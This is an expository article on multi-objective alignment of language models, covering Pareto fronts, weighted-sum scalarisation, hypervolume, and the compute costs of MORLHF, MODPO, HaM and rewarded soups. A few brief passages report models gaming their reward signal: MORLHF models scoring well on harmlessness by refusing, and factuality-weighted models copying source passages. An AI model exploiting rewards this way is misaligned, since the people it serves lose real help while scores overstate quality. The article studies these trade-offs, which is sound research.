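# Covering the Pareto front of aligned language models, and the compute spent on regions no one wants

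## Conflicting values and the Pareto front

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several values at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These values, called objectives, often conflict. A model that answers every question in full will sometimes help someone do damage, but refusing every question that looks risky would fail the many people who ask for innocent reasons. Users and the companies that deploy models also disagree about the right balance, so no single compromise suits all of them. Multi-objective methods therefore try to offer every good trade-off between the objectives, a set called the Pareto front.

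Covering the whole front takes compute, some of which may go to trade-offs that nobody wants. A company that sells homework help to children has no use for a model that gives up most of its harmlessness for a little more helpfulness, but a method that covers the whole front will train for that trade-off too. The amount of wasted compute depends on what the developer knows about people's preferences before training and on the method used. Some developers train a separate model for each trade-off, some train a few models and combine them, and some train a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

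The conflict is already present in the training data. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored both responses in each pair on both values. In a large proportion of pairs, the response that scored higher on one value scored lower on the other. Training on such a pair to improve one value lowers the other.

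### How developers align a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This gives it knowledge but doesn't determine how it should behave. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: if half of all people hold some misconception, the model should know about it without asserting it in half of its answers.

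Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next step. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Writing good responses is slow, and comparing two responses is often easier. A reward model is a learned function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, standing in for a human judge. Developers fit it to human comparisons, commonly by assuming that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

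$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

A one-point lead then means that about 73 per cent of judgements favour the higher-scoring response. In multi-objective work each objective has its own reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The language model, which this literature calls a policy and writes as $\pi$, generates responses; the reward model scores them; and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is online training, meaning training on responses that the current model generates. The quantity to maximise is

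$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

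Human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, but their reward model gave each response a single score. That score combined the three values in whatever balance the raters had struck, and users could not change the balance afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

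Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives a response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the model itself, and in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. The developer can then fit the language model directly to pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimising

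$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the comparison formula above. The KL penalty has not gone away; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it enters through the reference model in the formula. DPO in this form learns from a fixed dataset, which makes it cheaper than RLHF.

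All these steps change the model's parameters, so a developer who wants ten variants of a large model would ordinarily have to store ten full copies. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, called an adapter. The adapter adds the product $UV$ of two thin matrices to a frozen parameter matrix $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $U$ is 4,096 by 8 and $V$ is 8 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in $W$.

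### Dominance, weights and a model that no weighting selects

Suppose there are $M$ objectives, and write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average score that model $\pi$ earns on objective $i$ over many prompts. Model $\pi$ dominates model $\pi'$ when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$J_i(\pi)\ge J_i(\pi') \text{ for all } i, \quad\text{and}\quad J_j(\pi) > J_j(\pi') \text{ for some } j$$

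The Pareto front is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. Improving a model on the front on one objective always makes it worse on another.

Suppose four models have the following (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores: A (9, 2), B (5, 5), C (4, 4) and D (2, 9). B beats C on both objectives, so nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, because each scores higher than each of the others on one objective. These three models form the Pareto front.

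To choose among them, or to train towards one of them, a developer needs a statement of priorities. The common form is a weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1,\dots,w_M)$, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and express how much each objective counts. Many papers call it a preference vector. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the example of a user who wants a model to be 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful, which is the vector (0.8, 0.2). Linear scalarisation then turns the several scores into one by adding them up with these weights:

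$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

The weighted sum of several rewards is itself an ordinary reward, so every tool built for a single objective still works. Putting the sum into the exact solution above gives the ideal model for a given weight vector, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\big)$, and a different weight vector generally gives a different ideal model. Reward models score on different numerical scales, so a weight of one half on a reward that varies by ten points has far more effect than the same weight on a reward that varies by one. Xu and colleagues rescale their rewards by mean and standard deviation before comparing them.

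For the four models the weighted scores come out as follows, with the columns giving the weight on helpfulness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

No choice of weights makes B come first. With a weight $w$ on helpfulness, A scores $2+7w$, D scores $9-7w$ and B always scores 5. B scores at least as high as A only when $w$ is at most 3/7, and at least as high as D only when $w$ is at least 4/7, so no weight satisfies both conditions. If these four were the only attainable models, a developer who tried the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get A or D from every run.

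A plot of harmlessness against helpfulness shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means pushing that line outwards until it last touches an attainable point. The segment from A to D passes through (5.5, 5.5), and B lies just inside it, in a dent of the front. The line therefore passes B before it reaches its last attainable point, at A or D, so B never has the highest score. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner with the same problem. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields somewhat less of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it satisfies two groups of clients, although there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most.

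Conversely, Lee and colleagues note that a model that actually maximises a weighted sum is guaranteed to lie on the front if every weight is above zero. If a weight is zero, it may not. For example, a fifth model with scores (9, 1) would tie with A if helpfulness had a weight of 1 and the other objective a weight of 0, even though A dominates it.

The dent matters less if policies can be random. A deployer could flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether to send it to A or D. The average scores would be (5.5, 5.5), which beats B on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues show that such mixtures can fill in every dent, and *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states more generally that once random policies are allowed, the Pareto front is the same as the set of policies that some weighted sum selects. Language models already choose their words at random, so in theory linear scalarisation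 can reach the whole front.

The gap closes only for someone who cares about averages. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes people who benefit from many runs of a policy from people who benefit from a single run. A commuter can make up for late days with early ones if her employer is flexible, but not if she pays a fine for each late arrival. Someone who asks the coin-flipping service one medical question gets an answer from either A or D, never one with the balanced scores of 5.5 and 5.5. B is still the better product for that user, provided that each of its answers is balanced and its scores aren't averages over similarly lopsided answers. The service must also keep two models running instead of one.

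Some other ways of stating a priority do select B. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one objective while holding the others above adjustable thresholds. In the example, B is the most helpful model with a harmlessness of at least 4. The Tchebycheff function, which Roijers and colleagues discuss, measures each model by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the ideal at (9, 9) and equal weights, the shortfall is 3.5 for A and D and 2 for B, so the function selects B. Roijers and colleagues add that, for any model on the front, some setting of the Tchebycheff weights selects it. Linear scalarisation is still the default in language-model work, however, and a claim that a method based on it covers the front strictly applies only to the part that weighted sums can reach.

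### Measuring a front with hypervolume

Comparing two methods means comparing two sets of models, so researchers summarize each set with a single number, usually its hypervolume. This is the area of score space (or the volume, with more than two objectives) that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.

With the reference point at (0, 0), A dominates the rectangle of 9 by 2 that stretches from the origin to its own scores, B a square of 5 by 5 and D a rectangle of 2 by 9. These shapes overlap, so the areas cannot simply be added. Cutting the union into vertical strips gives a height of 9 for helpfulness between 0 and 2, a height of 5 between 2 and 5, and a height of 2 between 5 and 9:

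$$2\times 9 + 3\times 5 + 4\times 2 = 41$$

Without B, the middle strip drops to a height of 2 and the total falls to 32, so B accounts for 9 of the 41 units. C adds nothing because its square lies inside B's. A developer who used only weighted sums would report 32 and have no sign that anything was missing.

Hypervolume is popular in large part because it always gives a higher value to a set that dominates another set. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes it as the only common measure that does this. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that its value can change considerably with the choice of reference point. Hypervolume also credits every part of the front by area, whether or not anyone wants a model there.

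### When someone states the preference

In the classical literature, a person can state their preferences before the optimisation, during the search, or after seeing the whole front. This choice determines how much training is needed.

If the weight vector is known beforehand, one model is enough. A deployer who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 needs only A, not B or D. But people rarely know their weights. Roijers and colleagues cite a familiar finding from decision analysis that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues add that weights give poor control over outcomes, since doubling the weight on an objective need not double the result. In practice, an engineer tends to guess the weights, train a model, dislike its behaviour, then adjust the weights and train again, with only a partial idea of what each change will do.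 The engineer also ends up making a decision that belongs to somebody else. A government should decide how a reservoir trades irrigation against flood risk, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness may be just as important.

If the choice comes afterwards, the developer must first produce a set of models that contains a good option for every possible preference. The size of this set depends on what kinds of preference are possible. Among the four models, A and D suffice for users who judge by a weighted sum, whatever their weights. For users who merely want more of each objective, and who do not accept random mixtures, the set must also include B. Producing a whole set makes sense when the preference is bound to vary. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport authority that pays for its pollution at a market price that changes daily. Computing a new plan each morning may be infeasible,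 so the authority computes a set of plans once and picks from it each day according to the price. A company whose chatbot serves the general public is in much the same situation, because preferences vary from user to user.

This second arrangement can be wasteful. Hayes and colleagues criticise treating the full Pareto front as the default goal, because the front is often too large to compute and much of the time may go into solutions worth very little to the user. They recommend using whatever is known about the user's wishes, even if it is rough, to shrink the set before any training begins. If a deployer will not accept a harmlessness below 5, the run that produced A served no purpose. Trade-offs like A are an undesired region for that deployer, which means that a method trains for them but the deployer would not choose them.

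Interactive search lets the person learn what is possible while the search is running. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system and tests it on radiation plans for cervical cancer. A clinician might want more than 95 per cent of the tumour covered and refuse anything under 90 per cent, while keeping the dose to the bladder below a strict limit. Mapping the possible plans densely can take hours, during which the patient may be under anaesthesia. In each round the system shows a few plans, the clinician moves one target or limit, and the system updates its estimate of what she wants and searches for plans that fit it. Because people worry about what they have not been shown, a separate component looks beyond the stated limits for better plans the search might have missed.

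This interactive approach is hard to apply to language models because each new candidate may require a training run, and a person cannot wait days between questions. It is useful only if the developer can produce or approximate candidates quickly and with little compute.

Hayes and colleagues list six practical scenarios. In two of them, one policy is enough because the preference is known in advance or the system elicits it during learning. The other four call for a set of policies because the preference becomes explicit only later, stays implicit in the user's choice, changes over time, or may be revised when the user reviews the chosen policy. A developer who trains a single model for a preference that later changes must retrain it, and users get worse behaviour in the meantime. Whether training the larger set is a sensible precaution or a waste of compute depends on how likely such changes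 are and how large they could be.

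## One training run per weighting, and what it wastes

The most direct way to offer several trade-offs is to choose a list of weight vectors and train one model for each, fixed at that trade-off. Developers can do this with reinforcement learning, called multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), or with MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO. Both methods are easy to understand, and researchers use MORLHF as the standard to match when they develop methods that need less compute. The drawback of both is that every added trade-off requires another training run.

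### MORLHF

A MORLHF run starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, a set of prompts, one reward model per objective and one weight vector. The run is ordinary RLHF, except that every reward model scores every response and PPO maximises the weighted sum of the scores, less the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

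Suppose a refusal scores 2 on harmlessness and −1 on helpfulness, and a detailed answer scores −1 and 2. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the refusal earns 1.4 and the answer −0.4, so the model learns to refuse. With a weight of 0.2, the totals swap. PPO optimizes only the total, and the finished model doesn't accept a weight vector as input, so a developer who wants another balance has to train again from the fine-tuned model. The new run can reuse the reward models but not the responses, because the training is online.

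Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who introduced MODPO in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe reinforcement learning for language models as unstable and resource-intensive, and more so when the objectives conflict. In their question-answering experiments, the reward models for relevance and factuality gave each part of a sentence only +1 or −1, while the model for overall quality gave a continuous score. They suspect that this mixture made the learning signal noisier and worsened MORLHF's results.

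### MODPO

MODPO removes the reinforcement learning. It needs a dataset of human comparisons for one objective, say helpfulness, and a reward model for each of the others. The derivation follows that of DPO, with the weighted sum as the reward. Let helpfulness be objective 1. Rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF problem for $r_1$ gives

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_1}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i\ge 2} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

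As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels in a comparison of two responses, and what remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the data. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, write it compactly for two objectives. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness, $d$ the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $m$ the preferred response's lead on the other objective, according to that objective's reward model. The loss is

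$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta d-(1-w)\,m}{w}\right)\right]$$

At $w=1$ the margin term $(1-w)m$ disappears and the formula is plain DPO. At lower weights the margin changes how far the model should follow the human comparison. Suppose people find response P more helpful than response Q 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point, but P is two points worse on harmlessness, so $m=-2$. The loss is lowest when the fraction inside $\sigma$ equals 1, that is, when

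$$\beta d = w\times 1 + (1-w)\times(-2)$$

With $w=0.8$ this comes to 0.4, and the model learns to favour P. With $w=0.5$ it comes to −0.5, and the model learns to favour Q, even though most people in the dataset preferred P. The sign changes at $w=2/3$.

Training has two stages. The developer first fits the reward models for the margin, or takes existing ones, and needs to do so only once. The developer then trains a separate language model for each weight vector. Zhou and colleagues say that the loss adds two lines of code to DPO. It divides by $w$, so it cannot be used at $w=0$. In their safety experiments, the $w=0$ model needed no additional training, because they had built the harmlessness reward model by training a language model with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, and that language model is also the specialist for harmlessness alone.

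In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same ideal solution for every weight vector. To compare them in practice, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of risky prompts with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They relabelled the examples with two existing reward models, so that the same models could grade the results fairly, and trained at six weights from 0 to 1. No humans graded the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing, a strategy that reinforcement learning finds easily. MODPO needed about 4 GPU hours per model, against nearly 14 for MORLHF, but it still requires a separate training run for each weight vector.

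### Counting the runs

The usual list of weight vectors is a grid. With a step of $1/n$, each weight vector is a way of dividing $n$ equal portions among $M$ objectives, and the number of ways is

$$\binom{n+M-1}{M-1}$$

Suppose a user wants the first objective to weigh at least 0.7. On a grid with steps of 0.1, seven of the ten portions must go to that objective, and the other three can be divided among all $M$ objectives. The number of relevant runs is therefore $\binom{3+M-1}{M-1}$.

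| Objectives | Runs in the full grid | Runs with a first weight of at least 0.7 | Share relevant | Runs that give some objective no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 10 | 15% | 30 |
| 4 | 286 | 20 | 7% | 202 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 35 | 3.5% | 875 |

The share shrinks as objectives are added because the wanted region is small in every direction. As the grid gets finer, the share approaches $0.3^{M-1}$, which is 30 per cent for two objectives and less than 1 per cent for five. The last column shows that with five objectives, seven out of eight runs give at least one objective zero weight, although the developer presumably included each one because somebody cared about it.

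Lee and colleagues spent 101.94 GPU hours on eleven MORLHF runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, or about 9.3 hours per run. At that rate, the full grid would take about 100 GPU hours for two objectives, 610 for three, 2,700 for four and 9,300 for five, which is just over a year on a single GPU. The 35 runs relevant to the user with five objectives would take about 320 hours, and the other 966 would take the rest.

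These totals are rough because they assume that a run takes the same compute however many reward models score each response, and because the compute per run varies enormously between set-ups. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,272.84 GPU hours for five MORLHF runs, also with a seven-billion-parameter model. At about 455 hours per run, the grid for five objectives would occupy one GPU for more than fifty years. The share of runs relevant to the user does not depend on the compute per run. MODPO reduces that compute several-fold, but going from two objectives to three multiplies the number of runs by six.

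In practice researchers use coarser grids. Gu and colleagues tested most methods at eleven weightings but cut MORLHF and MODPO to five because of the compute they require. Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third for three objectives, which gives ten models instead of 66. On that grid, a user who wants a first weight of at least 0.7 is left with only the model that gives the first objective all the weight, because the next highest weight is 2/3.

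### Dominated, unwanted and unservable models

Some runs produce dominated models, even though an exact maximiser of a weighted sum with positive weights always lies on the front. This happens because real training stops short of the maximum, some weights are zero, and the KL penalty slightly changes the objective from the weighted sum of rewards. It is hard to tell from published plots how common dominated models are. Zhou and colleagues, for example, omitted results that were not on any front to make their plots easier to read.

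Dominated models are likely when the objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues scored summaries of Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness to the post. The two reward models judged responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off, and many weightings gave dominated results. Tsoi and Dönmez found a clearer case when they trained MODPO on helpfulness and correctness. Every weight they tried improved both objectives over the starting model. Even with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. They trained each model only once, so small differences between weights may be noise, but a developer with this pair of objectives could probably stop after one or two runs. The result was partly foreseeable from the training data.

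A model can also look worse than it is because of how it generates text. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings, the models wrote long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words per answer. Blocking the repetition during generation raised scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15 without retraining. A developer who looked only at the original scores might have discarded a model that needed only this change.

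Other models lie on the front but nobody would choose them. Suppose one model scores 9 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and another scores 8.9 and 4. Neither dominates the other. A user who judges by a weighted sum prefers the first only if helpfulness has a weight above about 0.95, so the first is worth training only if such users exist. Zhou and colleagues found a more practical example in question answering. When most of the weight was on factuality, some models learned to copy passages from the source text, which reliably avoids false statements but answers the question poorly.

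Reward scores can also fail to reveal broken responses. Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. They found that 35 per cent of the MORLHF responses had collapsed, compared with 14 per cent for MODPO and 19 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. The test is crude, since it would also count a curt refusal, but a third of responses is a lot for a model whose scores place it on a Pareto front.

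Finally, some users may well want extremes that a deployer would refuse to serve, most obviously all helpfulness and no harmlessness. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, print sample answers from models at different trade-offs. When asked about drugs for suicide, the model at the helpful end listed several. The opposite extreme is harmless but hardly usable. Lee and colleagues asked their steerable model which animals people can hunt for fun. It declined to answer with all the weight on harmlessness, but with equal weights it named some animals and added advice about licences and local law.

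The deployer can exclude these extremes before training starts. Requiring a weight of at least 0.2 for harmlessness, for example, removes 506 of the 1,001 weight vectors in the grid for five objectives. This is only a partial safeguard, because a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum score. The developer needs some knowledge of the users to leave out models that nobody would choose, and can generally identify dominated models only after training and testing them. An extreme model that the deployer never serves may also be useful for training others, as in MODPO, where the harmlessness specialist supplies the margin.

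### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models

A grid can waste runs even inside the wanted region. Das and Dennis pointed out in 1997, as Lee and colleagues recount, that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the front. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, one more point of helpfulness is worth giving up $w/(1-w)$ points of harmlessness. Training moves the model along the front until the actual trade-off rate reaches that level. This rate hardly changes where the front is nearly straight, so a small change in weight can move the model a long way. Where the front bends sharply, the rate changes quickly and the model hardly moves.

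Take an invented front on which both scores run from 0 to 1 and harmlessness equals $1-a^4$, where $a$ is helpfulness. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the best model for weight $w$ has

$$a = \min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{w}{4(1-w)}\right)^{1/3}\right\}$$

and eleven evenly spaced weights give these models:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
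| Helpfulness | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The runs at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 all produce the same model, because the harmlessness lost per unit of helpfulness gained never exceeds 4 on this front, and a weight of 0.8 is already enough to accept that trade. Harmlessness drops from 0.51 at a weight of 0.7 to 0 at 0.8, with no run in between. A user who wants a weight of at least 0.7 therefore gets only two different models from four runs. Someone looking for a harmlessness of 0.25 would need a weight of about 0.76, but the developer can't know this before seeing at least part of the front. Adding runs evenly across the grid would eventually fill the gap, but it would also produce more copies of the same model at weights above 0.8.

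Separate training can itself produce duplicates. Mukherjee and colleagues note that two runs with different weights may settle into similar solutions, since neither run uses information about the other's result. Gu and colleagues saw a related effect when they used weighted sums to choose training data. For each weighting, they fine-tuned a model on the 100 responses with the highest weighted scores. For many weightings, the selections overlapped heavily and the resulting models behaved alike. They then built a dataset whose front had a dent, and none of the weightings selected any responses from the dent. A developer who relies on weighted sums can therefore train several models that cover the same part of the front and still miss another part entirely.

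### Why cover the front anyway

The waste described so far is relative to a particular user or deployer. If a thousand users have preferences spread evenly over the eleven weightings for two objectives, each model serves about ninety of them and no run is wasted. A developer who releases a model to the public may not know who the users will be or how their preferences will shift after training.

A developer using MORLHF or MODPO doesn't have to train every model in advance. Each run is independent of the others, so the developer can start with the two or three weightings customers are most likely to want and train another when somebody asks for it. This works only if customers can wait for a training run, which rules it out for a chatbot that has to adapt to a new user immediately.

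The strongest reason to prepare a range of models beforehand is that people often know what they want only after seeing the options. Mukherjee and colleagues build on this. They also find weights a poor way to express a preference, so they propose skipping them, training several different models and letting the person choose. But a person can compare only a handful of chatbots, not 66 or 1,001, so the models need to be few and well spread.

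Their method, called HaM, trains the models together and maximises their hypervolume. For two models with scores $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ on two objectives, measured from zero, this is the area of two rectangles minus their overlap:

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 - \min(a_1,a_2)\,\min(b_1,b_2)$$

Two identical models at (0.6, 0.6) cover an area of 0.36, the same as one of them alone. A pair at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) covers 0.39. The identical models score higher under equal weights, averaging 0.6 each against 0.55, but the second pair, which offers a choice, scores higher on hypervolume. For more models and objectives, hypervolume can be calculated by adding and subtracting overlaps. This takes a term for every possible group of models, 31 for five models and 1,023 for ten, so it suits small sets. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe an approximation by random sampling but did not need it for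 their experiments.

HaM computes the scores in this calculation from a fixed dataset, rather than averaging rewards on newly generated responses. For each objective, a model's score measures how probable the model makes the dataset's responses, with higher-reward responses counting more. To save memory, the models share one network and differ only in their final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, five heads need about as much memory and training as a single model.

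The HaM experiments used language models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, mostly with five heads. They compared HaM with five models trained separately on weighted sums, and with Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes the desired rewards into the prompt. For harmlessness and humour, HaM's front dominated both alternatives in all three set-ups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both in one set-up and only the separately trained models in another; in the third, no method dominated. Eight heads gave a clearly better front than four. The experiments did not include MORLHF or MODPO, because earlier work had found Rewards-in-Context to be better than both. The models are also small by current standards. The results are reasonable evidence that joint training spreads models better than a handful of separate runs, but they don't show that HaM would match a well-trained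 set of specialists.

HaM also places its heads wherever they add the most area, regardless of which trade-offs people want. Some heads may land where a deployer would never let a model operate, as the one that listed drugs did. If the deployer rules out two of the five heads, users are left with three, which may not lie close together in the region they care about. Measuring the area from the deployer's minimum scores instead of from zero would remove the credit for models below them. But the deployer would have to set those minimums in HaM's own scores, which measure probabilities on a fixed dataset, not how harmless the model's answers are.

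## Training a few models and combining them

Instead of doing a training run for every trade-off, a developer can train a few models and build the others from them. This takes one run per objective rather than one per weighting, so five objectives need five runs, whereas the grid with steps of 0.1 needs 1,001. The developer can average the models' parameters to make a new model for each weight vector, or run the models side by side and combine their predictions during generation. An averaged model is as fast as any other model of its size, but averaging works only if the models have stayed similar enough. Combining predictions has a stronger mathematical justification but slows down every answer.

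### Averaging specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced averaging for models trained with different rewards. The developer starts from one supervised fine-tuned model and runs ordinary RLHF once per objective, each time with that objective's reward alone. This gives one specialist per objective. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of specialist $i$, the model for weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has the parameters

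$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\theta_i$$

For a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, each parameter is 0.8 times its value in the harmlessness specialist plus 0.2 times its value in the helpfulness specialist. This step needs no training. The coefficients don't have to equal the user's weights. The developer can try many sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the set that suits the user best.

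Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, so a half-and-half mixture of two good networks could easily be a bad one. Averaging works if the networks have a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that performance does not dip along the straight line from one set of parameters to another. For several rewards, Rame and colleagues require that, for every objective $k$ and all non-negative coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1,

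$$J_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, J_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average score a deployer would get by sending each prompt to specialist $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. An averaged model that meets this condition is at least as good as random switching between the specialists, and the deployer has to run only one model.

The condition is plausible when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, $\Delta_i$ the change that training made to produce specialist $i$, $f$ the network's output and $G(x)$ the derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. For small changes,

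$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big) \;\approx\; f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i w_i\,G(x)\Delta_i \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\, f(x;\theta_i)$$

Pre-training helps because it keeps the specialists close to their common starting point, so averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

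They tested the method with LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on several tasks. For two summarisation tasks, they compared the averaged models with a full set of MORLHF runs. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for MORLHF, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Two training runs thus produced almost the same front as one run per weighting. Summarisation may be an easy test, though, because Lee and colleagues found little conflict between two similar rewards on Reddit posts.

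### Training at mixed weightings

Rewarded soups trains every model at a corner of the weight space, where one objective has all the weight. At the 9.3 GPU hours per run that Lee and colleagues needed, five specialists take about 46 GPU hours, compared with 9,300 for the full grid, so the waste is small in absolute terms. But few users want a specialist, and some specialists are ones no deployer would serve. Most users probably want a model from the middle of the space, which is farthest from any model the developer trained.

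Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example how an average of specialists can miss the best model. Imagine a model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The table adds the scores, and one further model, to their example.

| Model | $(x,y)$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
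| Specialist for $r_1$ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Specialist for $r_2$ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Average of the specialists | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Trained with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |
| Trained with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | (1.6, −0.26) | −1.96 | −4.13 | −3.04 |

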